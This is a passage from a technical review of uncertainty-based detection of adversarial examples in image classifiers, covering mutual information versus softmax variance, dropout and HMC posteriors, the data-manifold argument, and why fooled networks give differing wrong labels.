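This limit can help an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, and Smith and Gal point out that this tends to reduce entropy as a side effect, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Once the entropy is low enough, mutual information must be low too. But the limit applies to the probabilities averaged over the dropout passes, and an attack calculated with dropout off may make the ordinary network very confident in a wrong answer while leaving those averaged probabilities spread out.

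Each measure gets its own threshold, so mutual information can detect an altered digit that predictive entropy misses, even though its score is lower. Suppose the threshold for predictive entropy has to be 0.7 to avoid flagging ambiguous clean digits. An altered digit with a predictive entropy of 0.5 and a mutual information of 0.4 would then go undetected. If the same clean digits have a mutual information below 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 on that measure would catch the altered one.

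### Why softmax variance behaves like mutual information

Feinman's group chose the variance without deriving it from information theory, and Smith and Gal call that choice somewhat ad hoc. They explain its success by showing that the variance is the leading term in a series for mutual information. The derivation starts by writing mutual information class by class:

$$I = \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}\log p_{t,k} - \bar p_k \log \bar p_k \right)$$

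The Taylor series of the logarithm around 1 is $\log p = (p-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2 + \dots$ Keeping only the first term turns $p \log p$ into $p^2 - p$, and so

$$I \approx \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}^2 - \bar p_k^2 \right) - \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k} - \bar p_k \right)$$

The second sum is zero because $\bar p_k$ is the average of the $p_{t,k}$. The first sum is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the summed variance $V$. For the disputed input, this approximation gives 0.405, which is 82% of the exact mutual information of 0.495. For the other two inputs, both quantities are zero.

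The approximation is much worse for small probabilities, because the series is centred on 1. At $p = 0.05$ the logarithm is −3.00, but the first term of the series is only −0.95. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the averaged probabilities instead and get

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$ is the variance of class $k$ across the passes. Dividing by the average gives more weight to disagreement over unlikely classes. Without this correction, the variance of an unlikely class is always small: a class with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, however violently the passes disagree about it.

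As a result, variance and mutual information can rank two inputs in opposite order. Suppose two passes on one image give (0.98, 0.02) and two give (0.82, 0.18). The average probability of the top class is 0.9, the summed variance is 0.013, and the mutual information is 0.040. On another image, two passes give (0.59, 0.41) and two give (0.41, 0.59), so the summed variance and the mutual information are both 0.016. The second image has the higher variance, but the first has the higher mutual information. Many adversarial examples resemble the first image, in that the network gives them a wrong label with high average confidence.

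Toure and Stephens's formula yields 0.036 for that first image, close to the exact value. It fails when a few passes differ sharply from the rest. If 99 of 100 passes give (1, 0) and one gives (0, 1), the formula yields 0.5, while the exact mutual information is 0.056. Toure and Stephens therefore add a check on how skewed the probabilities are to flag such cases. A detector doesn't need either approximation, since the exact formula uses the same passes and takes hardly any extra computation.

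The variance also has a justification of its own. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a yes-or-no question and split the variance of the answer:

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}(1-p_{t,k}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about class $k$, which splits exactly into an aleatoric part, the first term on the right, and an epistemic part, the second. Summed over both classes, the total uncertainty is 0.5 for the disputed input (0.095 aleatoric and 0.405 epistemic) and 0.495 for the ambiguous input (all aleatoric). Knowing the right probabilities would reduce the expected logarithmic loss by the mutual information and the expected squared error by the summed variance.

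Sale and colleagues compared the two scores on images from outside the training data, using ensembles of five networks. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on MNIST digits, the ROC-AUC was 0.882 for the variance and 0.895 for mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the values were 0.761 and 0.760, respectively. Neither test contained adversarial examples, but the small gaps suggest that choosing between these two scores matters less than choosing between either of them and predictive entropy.

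### Blending two digits

To test whether mutual information is unaffected by ambiguity, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages the two images pixel by pixel, which leaves both digits faintly visible, like a double exposure. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and reconstructs the image from that list. Averaging the latent codes of two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives one coherent digit that could belong to either class.

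Predictive entropy rose along both the latent path and the pixel path between the two digits wherever the class became unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent path but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel path. The same pattern appeared in halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes, where only mutual information distinguished pixel blends from latent ones.

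Smith and Gal's explanation is that the training set contains digits resembling the latent blends, so the weight samples agree that these images are ambiguous. The training set contains nothing like a double exposure, so the samples give conflicting answers on those images. This explanation assumes that the autoencoder keeps its blends close to the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural data are supposed to lie. Smith and Gal accept that it does so reasonably well, but they don't measure this separately.

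The pixel blends had high mutual information even though they were not attacks, so a detector based on this score would flag a harmless double exposure along with an adversarial example. Rawat and colleagues found that random noise and adversarial changes raised their three scores in very similar ways. Smith and Gal also found gaps where the dropout network was confident about nonsense images, so an unfamiliar image may not get a high score.

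### Objections to the split

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Their example is a two-class problem in which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, a common way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information is then only 0.19 nats, while expected entropy is 0.5, so the formula attributes most of the uncertainty to the input. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the samples are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, even though this rules out every probability in between. The objection is serious if the score is used to measure ignorance, but weaker for a detector, which is meant to detect conflict.

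Their experiments raise a more practical problem, because the same clean, ambiguous image can have low mutual information under one way of drawing weights and high mutual information under another. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square, which are ambiguous but not strange. An ensemble behaved roughly as expected, with most of the added uncertainty in the aleatoric part. A Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a normal distribution around those of one trained network, put most of it in the epistemic part, which mutual information measures. Smith and Gal's result for latent blends, which came from dropout on MNIST, may therefore not hold for other networks.

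Expected entropy also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Wimmer and colleagues trained on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which should leave the ambiguity of the test images unchanged. In three out of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. A network with too little data can give vague probabilities on every pass, which the formula counts as ambiguity in the image. A disagreement-based detector can therefore miss an unfamiliar image if every weight sample gives the same vague probabilities.

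Two papers add to these doubts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that mutual information is the part of uncertainty that more data removes. It separates a component that shrinks with more data of the same kind from one that needs a different kind of data. For example, more upright digits might never settle how to label a sideways one. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty. It adopts the class-by-class variance from Sale and colleagues instead.

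Changing the disagreement score cannot make up for poor weight samples. Toure and Stephens compared scores on retinal photographs, images from outside the training data, and data with deliberately wrong labels. Across these tests, the quality of the approximate posterior affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of score.

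## Why an adversarial input should raise disagreement

A detector based on disagreement needs a reason to expect that weight samples which agree on a clean image will differ once an attacker has altered it. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold.
2. The exact posterior is uncertain there, because networks that fit the training data equally well can give conflicting answers away from it.
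3. Dropout samples reproduce that uncertainty.
4. Fooling the classifier does not by itself remove the disagreement.

This argument for expecting a high score applies only to images for which every premise holds. Other images may still score high for other reasons.

### Leaving the manifold

Moving along the manifold of handwritten digits changes something meaningful, such as the slant or the thickness of the stroke, and a long enough move turns one digit into another. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change has no such meaning, since a person still sees the original digit, so it must push the image off the manifold. They took this as an assumption and distinguished three cases:

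- **Far from the wrong class.** The image has crossed the decision boundary, where the network's label changes, but is nowhere near the training images of the class it now gets.
- **In a pocket.** The image is close to the wrong class's part of the manifold, though not on it, and far from the decision boundary.
- **Near the boundary.** The image is close to both the wrong class's part of the manifold and the decision boundary.

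Measuring an image's distance from the training images of its predicted class should catch adversarial images that lie far from that class. Feinman's group added the dropout score to catch images that this measure misses, but acknowledged that detection is very difficult when an image lies in a pocket, a gap within the region that the class's training images occupy.

Near the boundary, the softmax can raise disagreement whether or not the input lies on the manifold. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose dropout moves that difference up or down by 1. Around a difference of 6, the probability of the leading class varies only from 0.993 to 0.999, but around 0, on the boundary itself, it varies from 0.27 to 0.73. The probabilities disagree far more at the boundary even though the logits vary by the same amount. A clean, ambiguous digit also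 lies near a boundary, so this effect alone can't distinguish it from an attack.

To estimate the distance from the training data, Feinman's group used a density score:

$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$, $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. On CIFAR-10, 92.4% of the C&W images and 76.4% of the BIM-A images had a lower density than the original images they were made from.

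Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on the same dataset: 80% of their adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. The two groups used different networks and considerably different attacks. Feinman's group used the L0 version of C&W, which changed the images by an average L2 distance of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, with changes about one sixteenth as large. The size of the change can't fully explain the opposite results, because Feinman's BIM-A images changed by only 0.48.

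An altered image can have a high density in the last hidden layer without lying on the manifold of natural images. The high density means that the network's features for the image resemble those of the wrong class, and an attack changes the label by producing such features. This is still a problem for a dropout detector, because networks with dropout only in their last layers compute the same earlier features on every pass. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that the dropout score detected most of these attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not try to evade it, so the score must depend on something that the density does not measure.

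Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance from adversarial examples to the data manifold in pixel space. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. After attacking the images with PGD, they searched for the closest point on the manifold with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, which means that the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They got the same result on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

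One reason for caution is that changes to the images' plain background may account for part of the distance that Stutz and colleagues measured. Carlini and Wagner found that a different detector appeared to work on MNIST because of border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural digits but not in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

Almost any change to an image moves it off a thin data manifold at nearly a right angle. If the manifold has ten dimensions and the image has 784 pixels, on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of a random change's squared length lies along the manifold. Being off the manifold therefore cannot distinguish an attack from random noise. In Feinman's experiments on MNIST, however, 99.5% of BIM-A images and 79.5% of FGSM images had a higher dropout variance than noisy images with changes of the same size. This is probably because attacks, unlike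 random noise, move images toward a decision boundary.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class, then changed an image's latent code instead of its pixels. Some of the decoded images fooled the classifier through natural-looking variations, such as an 8 without its tail. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on natural data that was not in the training set.

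Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a synthetic problem in which the data manifold is known. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then ran a version of PGD that returns the point to its sphere after each step, and found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

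Gilmer and colleagues also proved that in high dimensions a very low error rate still leaves errors close to most points. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 only about doubles the distance. The bound holds for any model on this dataset, but nobody knows how closely natural images resemble spheres.

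A network with a more suitable architecture, trained in the same way, learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so the errors are avoidable. The experiment still shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold. Ordinary attacks usually move inputs off it because that is the easiest way to change the label.

### The theorem about idealised models

Gal and Smith (2018) formalised the claim that Bayesian networks are uncertain off the data manifold in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, a companion to their paper on uncertainty measures. For two classes, call a prediction confident if one class has a probability above $1-\tau$, with $\tau = 0.1$ for example. Under their definition, a misclassified input is adversarial only if the network's prediction is confident.

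Their theorem has two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The network labels every training image correctly with probability 1, and its architecture ignores every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged. For images, this might include small shifts.
- **Uncertainty elsewhere.** Around each training image, and each transformed copy of it, there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident. Outside all these balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$ this is 0.325 nats.

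The balls exist because the network's output is continuous, so it cannot jump from a probability of 1 to a low one without passing through the values in between. The network confidently gives any input inside a ball the label of the training image at the centre, which is correct. Any input outside every ball has mutual information above $H(\tau)$. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above $1-\tau$ for that input. This proves that no input is adversarial.

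Without the invariance condition, a useless model that recognises only its exact training images and rejects everything else could satisfy the theorem. On the concentric spheres, a rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere, because every other point on that sphere is a rotated copy. A Bayesian network without that invariance would have no adversarial examples there either, but it would reject almost every legitimate point.

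The argument depends mainly on its condition on uncertainty, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition requires the weight samples to disagree strongly wherever the network isn't confidently right. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a network exists. They also note that uncertainty has to rise fast enough with distance from the training data, and that in some Bayesian models it rises too slowly or not at all.

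Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a photograph's label, so Gal and Smith treat low test error as evidence that real networks have learned roughly the right invariances. This evidence can be weak. The spheres network made no errors on 20 million test points but misclassified other points near most of them.

### Tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gal and Smith drew their weight samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to get close to the ideal. They also needed images whose probability under the data distribution they could calculate, so they trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent code on MNIST. They then placed a small normal distribution on the code of each 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 random draws into new digits, which they call Manifold MNIST.

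A gradient attack on an ordinary network made these images less probable under the known distribution, even while they still resembled the originals. With HMC samples, mutual information was higher for less probable images. Both results agree with the argument on this dataset, where the manifold has only two dimensions.

Gal and Smith then ran an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They compared it with random noise of the same maximum size, on an HMC network and on an ordinary one:

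| Network | Largest change per pixel | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger size, the ordinary network was almost always wrong, with almost total confidence. The HMC network changed its label on about a third of the images, with high entropy. Its uncertainty was nearly as high on images with harmless noise, so a detector based on it would flag those too.

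The attack computed each gradient from one new weight sample, which makes the gradients noisy. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the predictions of ten samples at every step. They ran 40 steps of PGD on an HMC network trained on the real MNIST digits, and allowed larger changes, up to 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, about as low as for a network with a single set of weights.

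Feng and colleagues tested the network's uncertainty separately. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected those with the highest predictive entropy, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network labels all clean images correctly and all attacked ones wrongly, perfect detection scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting every clean image first 12.5%. The HMC network scored 63.2% on MNIST, where it was somewhat more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it scored 47.7%, slightly worse than random rejection.

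Other evidence for HMC is mixed. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites experiments on a Bayesian version of the spheres problem in which HMC networks tended to be uncertain about adversarial examples. The paper also claims that HMC networks resist attacks, but Feng and colleagues found errors in its code and in the code for a related paper. One error was numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero, which left the attacks with little gradient information to use. With the errors fixed, an HMC network's accuracy under PGD fell from the reported 97% to 2.2%. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine Gal and Smith's HMC experiment.

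HMC is also impractical for most image classifiers. Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights and report no HMC results for CIFAR-10. It is therefore unknown whether the exact posterior of a large network would be uncertain about adversarial photographs.

### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal mapped where a dropout network is uncertain. They compressed MNIST into a two-number latent code, so that every digit became a point on a plane. They then decoded points from across the plane into images and computed the mutual information for each. The map was sensible near the training digits. Farther out, it had holes where the network confidently classified images that were essentially nonsense, including a shapeless one that it labeled a 2.

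Gal and Smith compared this map with one from HMC. The two measures of uncertainty were correlated across the plane, but at some points dropout's mutual information was zero while HMC's was not. The holes therefore come from the dropout approximation, not from the Bayesian model it approximates. An attacker can search for them without gradients by decoding points far from the training data and keeping those on which the network is confident. In a small test with 15 images, this search produced confidently classified nonsense 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. These images show that distance from the data does not guarantee disagreement, although they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense because a person sees no digit in them.

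Part of the problem is mathematical. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout on the hidden units only. The output's variance across masks is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $\psi$ sets negative values to zero, $w_i$ is the unit's output weight and $b$ is the bias. Each squared term is zero on one side of a threshold and rises ever more steeply on the other, so it is a convex function of $x$. A sum of convex functions is also convex. Along a straight line between two inputs, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the network is certain about two clusters of training data, it must be certain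 about everything between them.

This limit holds for any choice of weights, prior or training method. The exact posterior does not have it. In Foong's regression test on two clusters of points, HMC gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them, while dropout gave no more uncertainty between them than at the data.

Networks with two or more hidden layers can avoid the limit. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network can approximate any continuous pattern of variance, provided that dropout is not also applied to the inputs. But ordinary training often fails to find a suitable pattern, and their deeper networks could still be overconfident between clusters. The theorem also applies to raw outputs, whereas in a classifier the softmax can turn the same variation in the logits into much larger disagreement near a decision boundary.

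To fill the holes, Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their passes. Each network probably covers only one region of plausible weights, and different starting points may lead to different regions. Even a small pool filled some of the holes. Gal and Smith measured the effect of pooling. On MNIST, pooling four networks reduced the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% at a maximum change of 0.1, but at 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%. On photographs of cats and dogs, pooling five networks raised the ROC-AUC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77.

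The photograph result needs some caution because Gal and Smith followed the set-up of Smith and Gal's earlier cats-and-dogs experiment, and Feng and colleagues later found serious errors in that experiment's code. Smith and Gal acknowledge that pooling also has a theoretical weakness. The pool counts every network equally, so it represents the posterior well only if the regions have about equal probability and training reaches each about equally often.

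Feng's test compared dropout and HMC under the same attack. On MNIST, HMC scored 63.2%, while dropout scored 24.6%, far below the 50% of random rejection. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 47.7% and dropout 31.9%. Dropout therefore gave much less warning on MNIST than better weight samples would have, but on Fashion-MNIST even HMC scored slightly below random rejection.

### Fooling the classifier and removing the disagreement

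An attack can change an image's label without making the network certain of the new one. An image just across the decision boundary gets the wrong label while its averaged probabilities are still spread over two or more classes, so the weight samples can disagree. Pushing those averaged probabilities towards certainty reduces how much the samples can disagree, because the mutual information that measures their disagreement can't exceed the predictive entropy.

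Feng's results for dropout networks show how much depends on the attack:

| Dataset | Accuracy under FGSM | Rejection score under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Rejection score under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.2% | 83.3% | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.5% | 77.0% | 4.2% | 22.9% |

Both attacks were designed only to make the label wrong, not to avoid a detector. On MNIST, FGSM's single step made the network misclassify about nine images in ten and left it so uncertain that the rejection score came close to 87.5%, the score for perfect detection. PGD's 40 steps made it misclassify nearly all images and left it more certain about them than about clean ones. PGD kept raising the network's error on the true label after the predicted label had changed, and on these networks that also lowered the entropy.

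Feng's attack targeted the predictions averaged over dropout passes. An attack on the network with dropout off can also remove the disagreement. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had higher dropout variance than the original in only 4% of cases.

### How far the argument holds

The premise with the broadest support is that ordinary attacks move inputs off the data manifold, though the direct measurements come from simple images and an attacker can choose to stay on it. The exact posterior is uncertain off the manifold by definition in idealised models, but only sometimes in the small networks tested with HMC. Dropout reproduces this uncertainty inconsistently. Whether the sampled networks still disagree after a successful attack depends on how far the attack pushes the prediction past the decision boundary.

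The argument therefore makes a high score plausible for an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary, but does not guarantee one for every adversarial example. Detecting these boundary attacks well would not confirm the whole argument either, because closeness to the boundary can raise disagreement even if the weight samples carry no information about the manifold.

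## Why fooled networks often give different wrong labels

When several networks classify the same adversarial image, some may still give the right label. If they are all fooled, they may give different wrong labels or the same one. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call these outcomes "different mistakes" and "same mistakes". Dropout samples disagree if only some are fooled or if they give different wrong labels. If every sample makes the same mistake, the variation ratio is zero, although differences in confidence can still raise softmax variance and mutual information a little.

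### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose an altered digit fools two networks, and each picks its wrong label independently, choosing class $k$ with probability $q_k$. Their labels differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

With ten classes there are nine wrong labels. If two fooled networks give independent wrong labels, and all nine are equally likely, the probability that the labels differ is $1 - 9 \times (1/9)^2 = 8/9$, or about 0.89. For $C$ classes, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gives $(C-2)/(C-1)$, which is 0.999 for 1,000 classes.

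An attack usually favours one wrong label. If 80% of fooled networks output that label and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight wrong labels, each of those eight has a probability of 0.025. Two fooled networks then output different labels with probability $1 - (0.8^2 + 8 \times 0.025^2) = 0.355$.

More votes help considerably under these assumptions. The chance that ten independent networks all pick the favoured label is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so at least one vote would differ on 89% of the altered images. But assuming independence is optimistic. If every network gave the same wrong label on 80% of the images, adding more networks would not produce any disagreement on those images.

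Networks that resist the attack add to the disagreement. If the attack fools each network independently with probability $f$, and two fooled networks differ with probability $d$, then any two networks disagree with probability

$$2f(1-f) + f^2 d$$

With $d = 0.355$, this gives 0.59 when the attack fools half the networks, 0.47 when it fools 90% and 0.355 when it fools them all.

### How often a wrong label carries over

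Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how often other networks give the label an attacker chose. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They attacked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and for each they picked a target label far from the true one in meaning. The targeted attack always produced the chosen label on the network it was made for, but the other networks gave that label for only 0% to 4% of the images. Larger changes to the images did not help.

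Untargeted attacks that changed the images by about the same amount transferred far better. Between 61% and 95% of the images that fooled one network also fooled another, depending on the pair.

When a targeted image doesn't produce its target label on another network, that network may have classified it correctly or made a different mistake. Liu's team got some evidence on this by submitting the 100 targeted images made against VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose networks they could not inspect. They judged Clarifai's labels to be unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images and close to the target for 2%. Most of the successful attacks therefore caused a mistake other than the intended one, although Clarifai's labels were not the ImageNet classes, so matching them took some interpretation.

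Attacking several networks together makes the chosen label carry over to another network more often. Liu and colleagues maximised the chosen label's probability averaged over four networks and then tested the images on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% of the images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 38% to 46% when it was a ResNet. The ResNets were probably easier because the attacked group always contained the other two ResNets. The four attacked networks did not always agree either, and each gave the chosen label for between 63% and 99% of the images. An attack on an average can succeed even when one of the networks gives a different label.

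Higher rates have since been reached. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack made with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, between 14.6% and 97.9% of images received the chosen label, depending on the class and the network. For most of the networks, "road" was the hardest of the five targets listed. The paper attributes this to networks recognising some classes by colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate.

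Waseda and colleagues counted how often other networks gave the same wrong label as the attacked network and how often they gave a different one. They used three ten-class datasets, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the last of which has larger pictures of animals and vehicles. They kept only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, and only attacks that fooled the network they were made for. Most of the other networks' errors matched the attacked network's wrong label, and the more often an attack fooled another network, the more often that network gave the same wrong label.

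One of their experiments on CIFAR-10 gives exact counts. They made targeted PGD attacks on 5,000 images, first against a ResNet-18 alone and then against a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together. The table shows what a VGG-16, which neither attack used, did with the images that fooled the ResNet:

| Networks attacked | Images that fooled the ResNet | VGG-16 correct | Different mistake | Same mistake |
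|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 85% | 5% | 9% |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 65% | 7% | 28% |

When the attack on the ResNet alone fooled both networks, their labels differed in 37% of cases, close to the 0.355 calculated above. Attacking two networks together reduced this to 20%. In most disagreements, however, the VGG-16 was right. Including those images, the two networks disagreed on 91% of the images that fooled the ResNet under the first attack and 72% under the second. This case favours a detector, because the attacker ignored one of the two networks being compared.

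How often two fooled networks make the same mistake, giving the same wrong label, also depends on whether the attacker chooses that label. In another test, with 100 types of aircraft, untargeted attacks often led to same mistakes. With targeted attacks from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16, only 6.0% to 9.8% of the errors were same mistakes, depending on the attack method, compared with about 1% expected from random errors. The supplement to the published version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), shows that when networks made different mistakes after an untargeted single-step attack, their labels tended to stay within one manufacturer, so two networks might name two different Boeings.

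These results are consistent with Liu's. An untargeted attack changes the image in whichever direction raises the error fastest, which often leads towards a wrong class that is already close to the image in several networks. A targeted attack has to reach a chosen class that may be far from the image, and the direction that leads there seems to depend more on the particular network.

### Where the different mistakes come from

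An attack follows the gradient of one set of weights. Liu's team compared the gradients of their five networks for the same image and found them nearly at right angles. A small step that is very effective against one network therefore does little to another. In their tests, attacks that changed the image very little fooled the intended network but transferred poorly. Waseda and colleagues found the same for C&W and for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, these attacks hardly transferred even to an earlier version of the same network, saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data.

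Larger changes transfer because the networks' boundaries around the correct class have similar shapes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boundaries of different models lay close together in both adversarial and harmless directions. It also estimates that the adversarial directions around an input span about 25 dimensions, and that two models can share a significant part of this space.

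Networks agree less about the boundaries between wrong classes than about the boundary around the correct class. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that several networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish, changing it along VGG-16's gradient on one axis and in a random direction on the other. The regions in which each network recognised the fish lined up closely. Along the gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange". Farther out, the networks' labels differed, even among the ResNets. Training fixes the labels only near the training images, so separately trained networks can divide the space beyond them differently.

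Waseda's team found that on CIFAR-10, larger changes to the image made networks give the same wrong label more often, while the rate of different wrong labels stayed nearly constant or rose. When a larger change fooled a network that had resisted a smaller one, the network usually gave the shared wrong label. Larger changes therefore reduce the disagreement between fooled and unfooled networks, but some fooled networks still give different wrong labels.

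A second explanation concerns the patterns that networks use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that an attack often adds real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people cannot see. For two classes, written as $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, they define a feature as a number $f(x)$ computed from the image, and call it useful if

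$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still points to the right class, on average, after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new labels looked random. Yet a new network trained on these images and labels correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the chosen class.

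If two networks have learned the same non-robust features, an attack that manipulates those features should fool both and push them towards the same label. Ilyas's group trained five types of network on images perturbed by a similar attack on a ResNet-50. The types that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Waseda and colleagues extended the explanation to cases where networks make different mistakes. A perturbed picture of a cat may contain some features of a dog and some of a frog, and two networks that weight these features differently can then choose different animals. The supplement covers a simpler case with two classes and many weak features. In an example with 1,000 features, each feature has an average of 0.11 in the direction of the right class and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Network A gives the features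 weights proportional to 1, 2, 3, up to 1,000, and network B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are over 99% accurate. An attacker then shifts each of the first 500 features by 0.22 towards the wrong class, which reverses their average. Network A depends mainly on the untouched features and is still right more than 90% of the time, while network B is right less than 10% of the time.

To show that one image can contain features of two wrong classes, Waseda's team designed an attack that minimises the sum of the networks' losses, with a separate target for each:

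$$\sum_i L\big(F_i(x'), y_i\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is network $i$ and $y_i$ is the label the attacker wants from it. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the resulting images made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 give the two different labels the attacker chose for them. The rate was 92.0% for two ResNet-18s that started from the same initial weights and differed only in the randomness of training.

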